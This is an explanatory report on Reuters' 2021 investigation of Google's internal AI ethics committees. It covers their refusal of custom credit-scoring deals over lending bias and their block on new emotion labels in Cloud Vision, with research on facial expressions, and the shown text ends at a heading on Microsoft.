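# Reuters' 2021 investigation of Google's AI ethics reviews and the products they blocked

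## What Reuters reported and how Google reviewed AI products

On 8 September 2021, Reuters published *Money, mimicry and mind control* (2021), an investigation into the internal committees at Google, Microsoft and IBM that decide which artificial intelligence (AI) products carry too much ethical risk to build or sell. The trade publication Insurance Journal carried the full text as *How Big Tech Ethics Panels Are Putting Brakes on AI* (2021), crediting Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin with the reporting. They found that Google's cloud-computing division, Google Cloud, had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help it choose borrowers, and that Google had blocked new features for reading emotions in faces. Microsoft had restricted software that imitates a person's voice, and IBM had refused to customise face recognition for a client early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The reporters said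 these vetoes had not been made public before.

Nearly everything in the article about those decisions comes from the people who ran the reviews. At Google, they were Tracy Pizzo Frey, managing director for Responsible AI at Google Cloud, who sat on two ethics committees there, and Jen Gennai, who founded and led the company's central Responsible Innovation team. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, spoke for Microsoft, and Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy officer, for IBM. The two outsiders, Jascha Galaski of the campaign group Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the US congressman Bill Foster, discussed oversight in general, not the individual cases. Dave and Dastin quote no clients or salespeople and do not name the financial firm. They quote a few words from one internal document, a policy that Google Cloud circulated to staff after the credit decision.

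The article is therefore good evidence of what the committees decided, since officials who took part said so on the record, but weaker evidence of why they decided it. A rejected client might have given a different account. Euronews ran a shortened version, Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control*, which omits the three earlier credit proposals that Google had rejected and the 13 emotion labels that it had blocked.

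### The AI Principles

Google's committees existed to apply the AI Principles, which the company began drafting in 2017 and published in June 2018. The principles set seven objectives: AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be made available only for uses that fit the principles. They also list four kinds of application that Google would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) kept the same wording.

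The credit decision depended on the second objective, to "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias", which Google explained as avoiding unjust effects on people, particularly those related to characteristics such as race, gender, nationality or income. The four exclusions mentioned neither lending nor reading emotions, so someone had to judge whether each proposal violated a very broadly worded objective. Even the exclusion for harmful technologies required judgement, because it allowed Google to go ahead with a risky project if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. In December 2018 Google wrote that it had deliberately kept the principles high-level so that they could adapt as technology and circumstances changed. The company revised them in 2025, but the committees were applying the older text in the cases Reuters reported.

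### Three tiers of review

By the end of 2018, Google had a formal review structure and had used it to review more than 100 projects. Most passed, some changed during review, and Google held back a product in what it called a small number of cases. The Responsible Innovation team, which was central to the reviews, began with about half a dozen full-time employees. By 2021, hundreds of people across the company had some part in the reviews, which Google described as having three tiers.

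The first reviewers are the product teams, which include specialists in user experience, privacy, and trust and safety (preventing abuse of a product). These specialists can catch problems during development.

Dedicated review bodies form the second tier. The Responsible Innovation team served the whole company and drew on user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. Health, consumer hardware and Google Cloud also had their own review bodies. Google explained in its *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) that Cloud's deals with other businesses raise questions that its consumer products do not. Reviewers from the Responsible Innovation team joined Cloud's reviews to keep the two processes consistent.

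Google Cloud had two committees, which staff called Iced Tea and Lemonaid. Iced Tea reviewed products meant for many customers, and Lemonaid reviewed proposed contracts to build custom AI for a single client. Google's 2021 update lists a Responsible AI Product Review Committee and a Responsible AI Deal Review Committee, which appear to be Iced Tea and Lemonaid respectively, based on the work each did. Kahn (2022) reports in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*, a Fortune article, that Andrew Moore, then head of AI and industry solutions at Google Cloud, thought both nicknames were acronyms whose full forms people had forgotten.

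Moore gave an example of what came before Iced Tea, an algorithm Google Cloud was considering to detect whether factory workers were wearing the proper safety equipment. The software could benefit workers, but it could also violate their privacy, managers could use it to try to block a union, and a repressive government might adapt it to monitor public spaces and track dissidents. Kahn reported that Google had been wary of developing such software, but did not report that the committee had refused it.

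In this case, Google would be selling one tool to many buyers and could not know in advance who they would all be, so Iced Tea had to consider the worst plausible customer as well as the intended one. Lemonaid, by contrast, had a known client and a stated purpose to consider. One customer wanted a system that used breathing rate and tone of voice to judge how stressed callers to a support centre were. Moore said Google stayed out of that project because the danger of racial or ethnic bias was too great.

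The third tier was the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC). Google described it as a rotating group of senior executives from its product, research and business sides, and Reuters put its size at over a dozen executives and engineers. The council took cases that were especially difficult, would set a precedent or would affect several products, and it could make policy for the whole company. In 2018 it backed a proposal from Cloud's product reviewers not to offer general-purpose face recognition. After several reviews of text-to-speech projects reached it, the council settled on a company-wide approach, which included not releasing the underlying models openly, for fear of misuse. In 2021 it considered large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, and decided that research could continue cautiously but that no such model should launch without a full review. The council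 also made the emotion ruling that Reuters reported.

Google has since reorganized its reviews. In 2022 it moved the Responsible Innovation team into its company-wide compliance office, according to its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) describes a forum at its research laboratory, Google DeepMind, that approves the release of models, and other forums that review the applications built on them. A separate AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council brings together senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

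### From request to decision

Any Google employee could request a review of a product, research paper or partnership, and reviewers also searched the pipeline of research and customer deals for projects that looked risky. Cloud had more specific triggers, which Pizzo Frey described in a company blog post, *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (2020), signed as Tracy Frey. Cloud reviewed new products that used advanced technology, as well as similar products already on sale when the process started. It also reviewed deals in which Google would build custom AI for the client, well before signing. By that description, Lemonaid would probably never have reviewed a deal in which a bank bought a standard Google tool and built its own credit model with it.

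In November 2020 Google explained the central review process to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The presentation, *Putting our AI Principles into practice* (2020), divides a review into four steps. At intake, the central team takes up the request and identifies the relevant principles. During analysis, reviewers weigh the scale and scope of the likely benefits and harms, question the project team and look for similar past cases. During adjustment, the project team runs technical tests, such as tests for unfair bias, and changes its approach on the reviewers' advice. Reviewers could also consult trusted advisers outside the company at this stage, such as human rights experts, according to Google's one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*. The central team makes the final decision, unless the case raises hard issues that could affect several products, in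 which case the senior executives decide.

Cloud's product committee worked similarly. It studied the social setting in which people would use a product, assessed opportunities and harms under each of the principles, and debated the case in a live meeting. This review produced an "alignment plan" for the product team to act on. The plan might limit the product to one use, add terms of service, or require published guidance on what the system does well and badly. The committee could also stop the product altogether.

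Teams usually had a chance to adjust a project before reviewers could refuse it. *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, a 2022 Google post, lists three possible results: approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, and non-approval. Google reported that most reviews that year ended in approval as long as the team applied the reviewers' suggestions, which makes the refusals in the Reuters article exceptions.

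Google's reviewers drew on past decisions when making new ones. Frey wrote that Cloud's reviewers had built up "case law", and the central team kept a library of case studies for the same purpose, which it revisited as new solutions appeared. Repeated cases about one technology could lead to a general policy, as when Google paused custom AI for judging creditworthiness after a series of separate proposals. Courts generally publish their reasons and often allow appeals, whereas Google published a handful of its cases. Frey argued that disclosing every decision would conflict with the company's privacy commitments and was unnecessary, and that people could come to trust the process if they understood how it worked. Outsiders still cannot check whether Google decided similar cases the same way.

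Frey preferred precedent to written rules because she had tried to draw up a checklist or decision tree that separated acceptable projects from unacceptable ones, as companies new to this work are tempted to do, and had concluded that it could not be done. In her view, whether a project fits the principles depends on the combination of the technology, the data, the use, and where and how the customer applies it. Two projects may be similar in these respects but are never the same. She added that the judgement is often subjective, varies between cultures and is hard to measure. The safety-equipment case fits her description, since the same algorithm could protect a worker in one factory and help to break a union in another. Lemonaid's decision the following month to stop taking any custom work on creditworthiness fits it less well, because that policy, though provisional, worked like a checklist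 rule while it was in force.

### Who decided at Lemonaid

Published accounts of Lemonaid differ on who could vote. Reuters, relying on Pizzo Frey, described a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers who voted unanimously against the credit project in October 2020. In its 2021 update, published some months after the article, Google described the deal committee as four senior executives from different parts of the business, all of whom had to agree on every decision, and said other stakeholders helped inform the discussion.

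Neither Reuters nor Google explains the difference. Perhaps about 20 people took part in the meeting, but only four of them formally made the decision. This is an inference with some support. In 2020 Google called the deal committee a decision-making body "with a clear quorum structure", which suggests that some members' presence mattered more than others'. However, in the Reuters account all 20 vote, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Google may instead have shrunk the committee between October 2020 and the end of 2021. Frey wrote in September 2020 that the standing members of Cloud's review committees ranged from people early in their careers to senior executives, which seems to fit the group of 20 much better than the group of four.

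The significance of the word "unanimously" depends on which group voted. If 20 people from different professions all voted against the credit project, the case against it must have looked strong from several directions. If Lemonaid could decide nothing until four executives agreed, every decision it made was unanimous, so a unanimous vote is little evidence of how close the argument was. Under that rule, one executive's objection was also enough to prevent the committee from approving a deal.

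## The credit-scoring deal that Google Cloud turned down

In September 2020, a financial services company approached Google Cloud because it thought AI could assess people's creditworthiness (how likely they are to repay a loan) better than other methods. Reuters reported that Google Cloud discussed the idea for weeks before Lemonaid, its committee for custom deals, voted unanimously against it in October. The committee also decided to turn down every financial-services deal related to creditworthiness until it could resolve its concerns about bias.

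The project appealed to Google Cloud because it expected AI-based credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it. Its AI tools for tasks such as detecting abnormal transactions had already attracted Deutsche Bank, HSBC and BNY Mellon as clients.

### The earlier decisions on credit

Google wrote in its 2021 update that it had treated credit as an area of concern for algorithmic unfairness since 2017, three years before the client made its proposal. In 2019 Iced Tea, Google Cloud's product committee, considered developing a creditworthiness product. It concluded that a product built with the technology and data of the time could have a disparate impact, meaning a markedly worse outcome for one group under a rule that does not mention the group, and could therefore conflict with the principle on avoiding unfair bias. The committee reconsidered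 the question in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion.

Those two decisions concerned products for many customers, so Lemonaid still considered proposals for custom work individually. In the year before its October refusal, it rejected three similar proposals, according to Reuters, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender.

Google is vaguer about the number, saying that Lemonaid evaluated "multiple" custom proposals on creditworthiness during 2020 and decided not to pursue "many" of them. It does not say what happened to the others. Lemonaid may have approved some, clients may have withdrawn some, and some may still have been under discussion when the pause began. Google has not said that it built a custom credit system for anyone in 2020.

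### Why lending records can mislead a model

Lemonaid opposed the deal because the system would have to learn from past data and patterns, and so might repeat discrimination from around the world against people of colour and other marginalised groups.

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In both groups 90% would repay a loan, but the bank's loan officers approved 800 people from group A and only 500 from group B. Engineers then train a model on those decisions to predict whether an officer would approve an applicant. The model predicts an 80% chance of approval for people in group A and a 50% chance for people in group B. When the engineers test it against the bank's records, it looks accurate because the records contain the same bias.

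If the engineers deleted the applicants' group from the data, the model could still produce a wider gap between the groups than the officers did. Suppose that 900 people from group A and 100 from group B live in the north of the city, that the other 100 from group A and 900 from group B live in the south, and that the officers looked only at group. They will have approved 770 of the 1,000 northerners (80% of 900, plus half of 100) and 530 of the 1,000 southerners. A model that uses only where people live will therefore score northerners at 77% and southerners at 53%. If the bank lends to everyone who scores above 60%, it will approve all the northerners and none of the southerners, which means 900 people from group A and 100 from group B.

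A real lender could have far more data than an address. Brookings' *Credit denial in the age of AI* lists social media profiles, the type of computer a person uses and where they buy their clothes among the data a credit model might include. It also warns that a statistical relationship in such data may be neither predictive nor legal to use. Each of these details could help a model infer race or gender even after engineers have removed those two fields from the data.

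A better approach is to train the model on who repaid. In the example, if the officers' choices within each group had nothing to do with the ability to repay, 720 of group A's 800 borrowers and 450 of group B's 500 would have repaid. The repayment rate in the training data would be 90% for both groups, and the bias in the approvals would disappear from the model's predictions.

However, the bank has no repayment records for the 200 people in group A and the 500 in group B whom it refused. Suppose instead that the officers had refused everyone in group B who had never borrowed before. The model would then have no examples of such people repaying, and its predictions about them would have to be based on other borrowers. It would also have fewer borrowers from group B to learn from, so it would probably make more mistakes about that group. The bank could fill the gap by lending to some people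 it would normally refuse and seeing who repaid, but that would take time and the bank would bear the losses.

Pizzo Frey described a similar gap in May 2021 in a Google Cloud podcast, *Responsible AI with Craig Wiley and Tracy Frey*. A grocery chain might use AI to decide what each shop should stock, based on past sales. In poorer areas, people may travel far to buy fresh food because their local shop does not sell it. The shop's records would show no sales of fresh food, so the system would order none and the chain would lose sales. A lender that learns only from its own past customers can lose good borrowers in the same way.

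Reuters did not report whether the client's system would have been trained on past approvals, repayments or something else, so the committee's reason is hard to assess. The objection is very strong against a model that copies past approvals but weaker against one that predicts repayment, which would still need testing on the kinds of people the lender used to refuse.

### Whether refusing the deal helped borrowers

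Turning down the project did not make existing lending fairer. In the example, if the bank abandons its model, the officers will keep refusing half of group B. The useful comparison is between the proposed system and whatever the client would use without it.

*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) studied US mortgages for which government-backed institutions carry the risk of default, so lenders have little risk-based reason to charge different rates to borrowers in the same risk category. It found that Black and Latino borrowers still paid more than comparable borrowers, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. Online lenders that relied on algorithms did about as badly as traditional lenders on loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, they had smaller gaps in what borrowers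 paid in some of the years studied.

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) again studied mortgages, comparing machine learning with older statistical models. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning, and in their simulations interest rates differed more between groups. Most of the effect came from the newer models' flexibility in fitting the data, and less from their inferring a borrower's race indirectly. The gap between groups could therefore widen even if a lender removed every stand-in for race.

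The two findings are compatible, because an algorithm may treat minority borrowers somewhat better than traditional lenders do even if a more sophisticated algorithm treats them worse than a simple one. Lemonaid's refusal looks better if the client was already using a conventional scoring formula than if it was relying on its staff's judgement, but Reuters did not report which it used. Studies of mortgages also provide little direct evidence about credit cards or business loans, which were part of the proposals Lemonaid had rejected earlier.

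It is also quite possible that the client got its system from another company after Google refused. Equifax, a credit bureau that sells its own models, says the industry has moved from simple regression to methods such as neural networks, which can detect more complicated patterns. In a podcast, Brookings (2025) included credit underwriting among the areas where the financial sector was already using AI.

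Google wrote in its 2022 update that its reviewers also consider the harm of not launching a technology, since an existing problem might otherwise continue, and gave medical diagnosis as an example. The same reasoning applies to people whom lenders currently refuse unfairly. Google had said in 2021 that it hoped AI would one day widen access to credit, so it knew of the possible benefit. But neither Google nor Reuters describes anyone comparing the proposed system with the client's existing method, and this omission is the weakest part of the published case for the refusal.

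The decision is still defensible. A faulty model can affect every applicant at once, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants they see. Google would also have built the system itself and shared responsibility for the results. A company can decline to build something it does not know how to make fair, even if its customer then does something no better. That is a sound reason for Google to turn down the deal, but it doesn't show that borrowers benefited.

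### What the sales teams wanted

Very little is public about how Google's salespeople reacted. Reuters reported that Pizzo Frey and her counterpart in sales were both eager for a broader ruling on credit deals after the earlier rejections. It did not name or quote the counterpart, or say whether the salespeople agreed with the refusals or just wanted a clear answer.

After the vote, Lemonaid told the sales team that Google Cloud aimed to develop credit-related applications someday. In a policy circulated to staff, the committee wrote that research into combating unfair bias first had to catch up with the company's ambition to increase financial inclusion through this "highly sensitive" technology. "Until that time, we are not in a position to deploy solutions," it wrote. Salespeople could therefore tell clients that Google was waiting, which was easier than telling a bank that Google disapproved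 of its project.

A sales manager could have practical reasons to want a rule that closes off a market worth billions. Lemonaid was already rejecting these deals one at a time, and each one took weeks of discussion. With a rule, salespeople can avoid raising a client's hopes and can offer the bank something else, such as a fraud-detection tool. They also don't have to explain why Google refused one lender and accepted another. These reasons are inferred from what would suit a sales team, since nobody from Google's sales team has publicly described its reasons.

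The pause may also have blocked a few deals that would have passed individual review, since Google says only that Lemonaid declined many of the credit proposals it saw in 2020. Perhaps the committee gave up its usual case-by-case approach because it thought the problem with lending data was too general for the details of any one deal to fix, which would have been understandable after four refusals.

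### What the pause did not cover

Google describes the policy as a pause across Google Cloud on developing "custom AI solutions related to creditworthiness". As worded, the pause covers systems that Google builds for clients but doesn't stop clients from building their own with Google's software.

The tools to do so were readily available. In May 2021, while the pause was in force, Google announced Vertex AI, a platform on which customers train and run their own machine-learning models. Craig Wiley, who ran the product, said in the GCP Podcast episode that customers could easily connect their own data to it. Vertex also had tools that showed how much each piece of information contributed to a prediction, and how the prediction would change if that information changed. A bank could use these tools to check a credit model for bias, but it would have to choose to do so and decide what counted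 as unfair.

Google's AI Principles at the time allowed for this distinction. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reproduces them in full, including a list of factors for judging likely uses of a technology. One factor is whether Google is providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or developing a custom solution. Google has more control over a system its own engineers design, and more responsibility for it. But who wrote the model makes no difference to a rejected borrower, and the pause did not protect borrowers from any biased model that a bank had built on Google's platform.

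Lending to businesses is a less clear-cut case. Lemonaid had rejected a proposal from a business lender, so its concern evidently went beyond personal loans, and the owners of small firms can face the same discrimination as other borrowers. The risk of racial or gender bias is much smaller in corporate credit research, where a bank analyst might use AI to summarise a large company's accounts before judging whether it can pay its debts. Selling a tool for that purpose would not show that Google had gone back to scoring consumers.

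Google also sells banks a product that scores their customers to find people and businesses that may be laundering money, rather than to predict whether they will repay a loan. *Testimony of Jeanette Manfra* (2025), given to a US House committee by Google Cloud's head of risk and compliance, describes this product, called Anti-Money Laundering AI. The product gives each customer a risk score based on their transactions, their connections to others and the identity information the bank holds. A wrong high-risk score could still harm a customer, for instance if the bank freezes their account. Google evidently considered some automated judgements about bank customers safe enough to sell.

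### Rules for generative AI in finance

Google later adopted a rule that does apply to some of its customers' decisions. The *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids people to use Google's generative AI for automated decisions that seriously harm someone's rights in high-risk areas, unless a human supervises. These areas include finance, employment, housing and insurance. A lender that let a Google chatbot reject loan applicants with no human involved would probably break this rule.

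The policy is much narrower than a ban on AI in lending, because it applies only to generative AI in the Google products that refer to it. A conventional scoring model that a bank trains on Vertex would fall outside it. The policy does not define human supervision, so a bank might have an officer study each refusal or approve hundreds of them an hour. Google also reserves the right to make exceptions, including where it thinks substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

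Supervision also does not deal with the problem that worried Lemonaid. The biased decisions in the invented example all came from human loan officers. An officer who shared their assumptions could find the model's refusals sensible and uphold every one. Supervision is more useful for catching individual mistakes, such as a refusal based on someone else's debts.

### The pause since 2021

Google confirmed in its 2021 update that the pause was still in place, which appears to be its last public statement on the matter. Its 2022 update describes Cloud's reviews of AI for finance and other industries but does not mention the pause. In 2023 Google carried out more than 500 reviews across the company, over twice as many as the year before, and named finance among the areas that received particular attention. According to an undated Google Cloud document, written after the 2022 update it cites,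 teams still assess the risks of early-stage custom work with customers. These sources do not establish whether Google would now accept a credit-scoring contract.

The December 2025 hearing on AI in financial services would have been a natural place to announce a change, but Manfra's testimony covered fraud, money laundering and how regulators should oversee banks' AI models, not lending or creditworthiness. As of December 2026, there is no known public statement that Google has lifted the pause, and none since 2021 that it remains in force, so it is unclear whether Google still turns lenders away.

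It would also be hard to tell whether Google had met its own condition for ending the pause, which was to wait until it could appropriately mitigate the risks. Google has not published a test for this, and research alone cannot supply one, because people disagree about what fair lending means. Suppose that 90% of one group and 80% of another would repay their loans, perhaps because the second group has lower incomes after generations of discrimination. A model that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve the two groups at those same unequal rates. To equalise the rates, the lender would have to refuse some people who would repay or accept some who would not. Even with more accurate predictions, Google would still have to decide whether to build a system with unequal approval rates or one that makes some of these errors.

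## The blocked emotion labels in Google's image-analysis service

Google's Cloud Vision API is a paid service that lets other companies' software send Google an image and receive a description of it. In 2015, Google added a feature that rates each face in a photo for joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. It later planned to add 13 more emotions, but its reviewers blocked them and began to reconsider the original four.

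### What the service returns for a face

For each face, the service returns the coordinates of a box around the face, the positions of features such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and the angle of the head, but it does not identify the person. It rates each of the four emotions on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or returns "unknown". It uses the same scale for whether the face is blurred, whether it is underexposed and whether the person is wearing something on their head.

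Google Cloud publishes a sample response for a photo with three faces. The largest face gets "very likely" for joy and "very unlikely" for the other three emotions. The confidence score for detecting that face is 0.93 out of 1.

The second face gets "very unlikely" for all four emotions. Someone who was frightened, bored or embarrassed could get the same ratings, because the service has no labels for those feelings, and a customer might mistake that person for calm. Google may have wanted more labels partly to fill such gaps.

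The third face is small, "likely" to be underexposed and "very likely" to be blurred. The software's confidence that it is a face is only 0.38, and its confidence in the positions of the features is 0.04. Even so, the software rates every emotion "very unlikely" rather than "unknown". The same four ratings can therefore describe a clear face with no visible emotion or a face the software can barely detect, and the customer has to check the other fields to tell which.

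Google's documentation lists a person's emotional state among the things the service detects. That is a stronger claim than saying a face looks joyful, and it is the claim Google's reviewers objected to.

### The rulings of 2020 and 2021

In 2020 the ATRC, Google's panel of senior executives, decided to hold back new services related to reading emotion. Iced Tea, the Cloud product committee, blocked the 13 emotion labels planned for Cloud Vision. Reuters named two of them, embarrassment and contentment, and did not report how close any of the 13 were to release.

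In 2021 Iced Tea also put the four existing ratings under review. In Reuters' article that September, Gennai and Pizzo Frey said the committee could soon replace the ratings with a system that would describe movements such as frowning and smiling without interpreting them.

Gennai said one of the ATRC's reasons was that inferring emotions could be insensitive, because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. Reuters did not list the council's other reasons.

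### Describing a frown without interpreting it

Psychologists can already describe faces this way using the Facial Action Coding System, which gives a number to each visible muscle movement, such as 4 for lowering the brow and 12 for pulling up the corners of the lips. A trained coder can record a 4 without deciding whether the person is angry, confused or concentrating.

Software can do some of this coding. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reported that the best programs agreed with expert coders at least about 90% of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing faces. In a 2017 competition with everyday photos, 38 programs scored below 83%, and below 0.65 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed movements and false detections. Programs have probably improved since, but *More than just smiling* (Manokara, Teulings and colleagues, 2026) still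 warns that such software misses very small movements and can mistake shadows for muscle activity.

Google's proposed system would have given customers a more defensible description, but they could still have guessed at emotions by writing one line of code that turned every "smile" into "happy". The change would have helped customers who only needed to detect the facial movement, such as a photo app that picks out the shot in which everyone is smiling. Google would also no longer have vouched for the guess about feelings.

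### How often the expected face appears

The scientific case against emotion labels is broader than the ATRC's published reason, which was about culture. Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, which covers all four of Google's labels if joy means happiness and sorrow means sadness. They asked whether people reliably make the face associated with an emotion when they feel it, and whether they make that face only then.

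To assess reliability, they drew on an analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols that combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The average correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The relationship is stronger than chance for most emotions but much too weak for reading one person's feelings from one photo.

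Much less is known about whether each face is specific to one emotion, because most studies do not report how often people make the face without feeling the emotion. Suppose, for example, that 200 people in a crowd of 1,000 are angry and 22% of them, or 44 people, are scowling, while 5% of the other 800, or 40 people, are scowling for some other reason, such as bright sunlight or concentration. Software that detected scowls perfectly and labelled each one "anger" would be wrong about 40 of the 84 people it labelled, and would miss 156 of the 200 who were angry. If 10% of the others were scowling instead of 5%, most of its anger labels would be wrong.

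Smiles have the same problem. Psychologists have often treated the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in one study, and 25 of 119 in the other. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

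The review also supports the ATRC's concern about culture. In many Western countries people read a wide-eyed, gasping face as fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read it as anger or a threat. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in small, remote societies during emotional events. The evidence that these expressions are universal came mostly from asking people to label photos or pose for the camera.

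Gennai's reason was therefore sound, but it understates the problem. Emotion labels would often be wrong even if Google sold the service in only one country, because people from the same culture make different faces when they feel the same thing. The council may have discussed this too, since not all of its reasons were reported.

### Google's own research on faces around the world

In December 2020, researchers from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, published a study in *Nature* that seems at first to contradict the ATRC's ruling from the same year. Two of them described it in a Google post, *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021). The team analysed six million public videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. For example, expressions that people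 associate with awe were more common in videos of fireworks, and expressions of triumph at sporting events.

English-speaking raters in India labelled the expressions in 186,744 clips, each one to three seconds long, to train the software, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. The researchers then ran the trained network on three million videos and used a separate network to sort the videos into 653 types of situation. Because this second network might have used people's faces to identify the situation, which would have made the result circular, the researchers repeated the analysis on another three million videos, identifying situations only from titles and descriptions. They found a similar but slightly weaker pattern.

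The study divided the world into 12 regions and found that 70% of the associations between expressions and situations in each region were shared across the world. Up to 30% varied, and neighbouring regions were generally more alike than distant ones. These findings are good evidence that facial behaviour has a lot in common across cultures, but they are also consistent with the differences that concerned the ATRC.

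However, the study did not measure what anyone in the videos felt. If guests smiled at weddings in every country, the software would find the same association everywhere, even if some guests were smiling out of politeness. Alan Cowen, the lead author, told Scientific American that the team did not claim to infer feelings from facial movements, and that the same expression at a sporting event might go with a better or worse experience in different cultures.

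Barrett, who wrote a commentary on the study, pointed out a further weakness in the labels. The raters all came from one country and had to choose from a list of emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl". Software trained on their answers could show that similar movements recur in similar situations, but not what those movements meant to the people who made them.

Cowen and Prasad also argued in the post against rating emotions in still photos, which is what Cloud Vision does. They wrote that what looks like anger at one instant may turn out to be awe, surprise or confusion, so their software followed each face over time. In May 2021 they thanked Gennai for her support, four months before Reuters reported her account of the ruling. She evidently knew of the project and did not treat its results as a reason to release the new labels.

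### Newer evidence

Later research has strengthened the case that cultures share many expressions. In *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that people produce emotional expressions in largely universal ways, with some cultural variation. One of the studies found that athletes from different parts of the world reacted to winning and losing at the 2004 Olympics with similar facial expressions.

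In another study in the review, American and Japanese students watched stressful films, sometimes with a high-status experimenter in the room. When the experimenter was present, the Japanese students hid their feelings by smiling, while the Americans' expressions stayed the same. Software that labelled those smiles "joy" would have been wrong about the Japanese students in particular, a problem close to the one the ATRC raised.

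Some researchers now find much more detail in faces than the traditional six emotions capture. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, had 5,833 people in six countries imitate expressions from photos and rate what each one conveyed. Using software, they found 28 dimensions in the answers. That could help a company predict how people will interpret a face, for example when designing an animated character, but it is different from knowing what the person in a photo feels.

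*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* addresses that question more directly. It analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Faces evidently contain some information about feelings, but a difference found across thousands of videos can still be too small to show reliably what one person is feeling.

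The study by Manokara and colleagues is the most relevant to the 13 blocked labels, since it tested whether finer distinctions between emotions are visible. The researchers filmed 163 Dutch speakers recounting times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Five emotions, including admiration, were not associated with any specific facial movements, and nine more did not significantly involve smiling. Nine of the 22 had a distinctive pattern, while others shared a pattern, such as raised eyebrows for both hope and inspiration.

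Even this test was fairly easy, because the participants chose the few seconds in which they thought they had shown each emotion most strongly, whereas a Cloud Vision customer may send a photo taken at any moment. The study did not include embarrassment or contentment, so it cannot show whether those two labels would have worked, but it suggests that Google would have had trouble finding 13 more emotions, each with a recognisable facial expression.

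### The call-centre stress detector

Google had similar doubts about the call-centre system that would have judged callers' stress from their breathing and voices. Kahn did not name the customer or say when Google declined the project. The bias Moore feared could arise if, for example, the software learned what a calm voice sounds like mainly from speakers with one accent.

The link between breathing and stress is also uncertain. Barrett and colleagues reported that hundreds of experiments had found no reliable match between particular emotions and particular changes in the body, including breathing. This evidence is only indirect, because stress is not one of the emotions they focused on. Still, a caller may be breathing quickly because of asthma or a flight of stairs, and a system with only the call's audio would have trouble distinguishing either from stress.

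Moore told Kahn that careful human review was the best safeguard against such problems for now. He did not think Google could solve them with an automatic check for bias, and said it made him "really angry" to hear people claim such a check existed.

### What happened to the four ratings

Google does not appear to have withdrawn the labels for joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. In August 2026, almost five years after Reuters reported that the committee might soon drop them, the sample response in Google Cloud's *Detecting faces* still included all four. Google Cloud's list of Vision features that it has retired or plans to retire did not mention them. The sample also had no ratings for smiling or frowning, the proposed replacement.

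Google has not published the result of Iced Tea's review. The committee may have decided to keep the ratings, approved a replacement that nobody built, or never finished the review. Google did keep working on the feature; Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* announce an upgraded face-detection model in December 2022.

The 13 blocked emotions do not appear in the documentation, so the block seems to have stayed in place. Google's reason for blocking embarrassment and contentment applies equally to joy and sorrow, but it continued to offer the older labels. Withdrawing a feature is harder than not launching one, because customers may have built software that depends on it. That could explain why Google kept the older labels, although it has not said so.

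On 19 February 2020, Google stopped labelling people in Cloud Vision images as "man" or "woman" and began using "person" instead. In the release notes, Google said that nobody can infer a person's gender from their appearance, and cited its AI principle on avoiding unfair bias. The argument for removing the emotion ratings is very similar, since they also depend on inferring something about a person that a photo may not show.

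Replacing "man" with "person" was simple, because customers still received a usable label. Removing the emotion fields could break software that expects them, but Google could have kept the fields and returned the service's existing "unknown" value for every face. Customers would have lost the ratings, but their programs would probably have kept running.

Google has also closed Celebrity Recognition, a face feature that its ethics reviewers had approved and that identified well-known people in images. According to Google's 2021 update, Cloud released it in a "highly constrained" form, only after several years of work and the ATRC's approval. Google announced in September 2024 that it would retire the feature, and set the shutdown for 16 September 2025.

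Google gave no reason in the notice. On the same day, it announced the end of a text-recognition product for customers' own computers, with the same shutdown date, which suggests it may have been retiring several products for commercial or technical reasons. There is no public evidence that an ethics committee asked Google to close Celebrity Recognition.

### Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion detection

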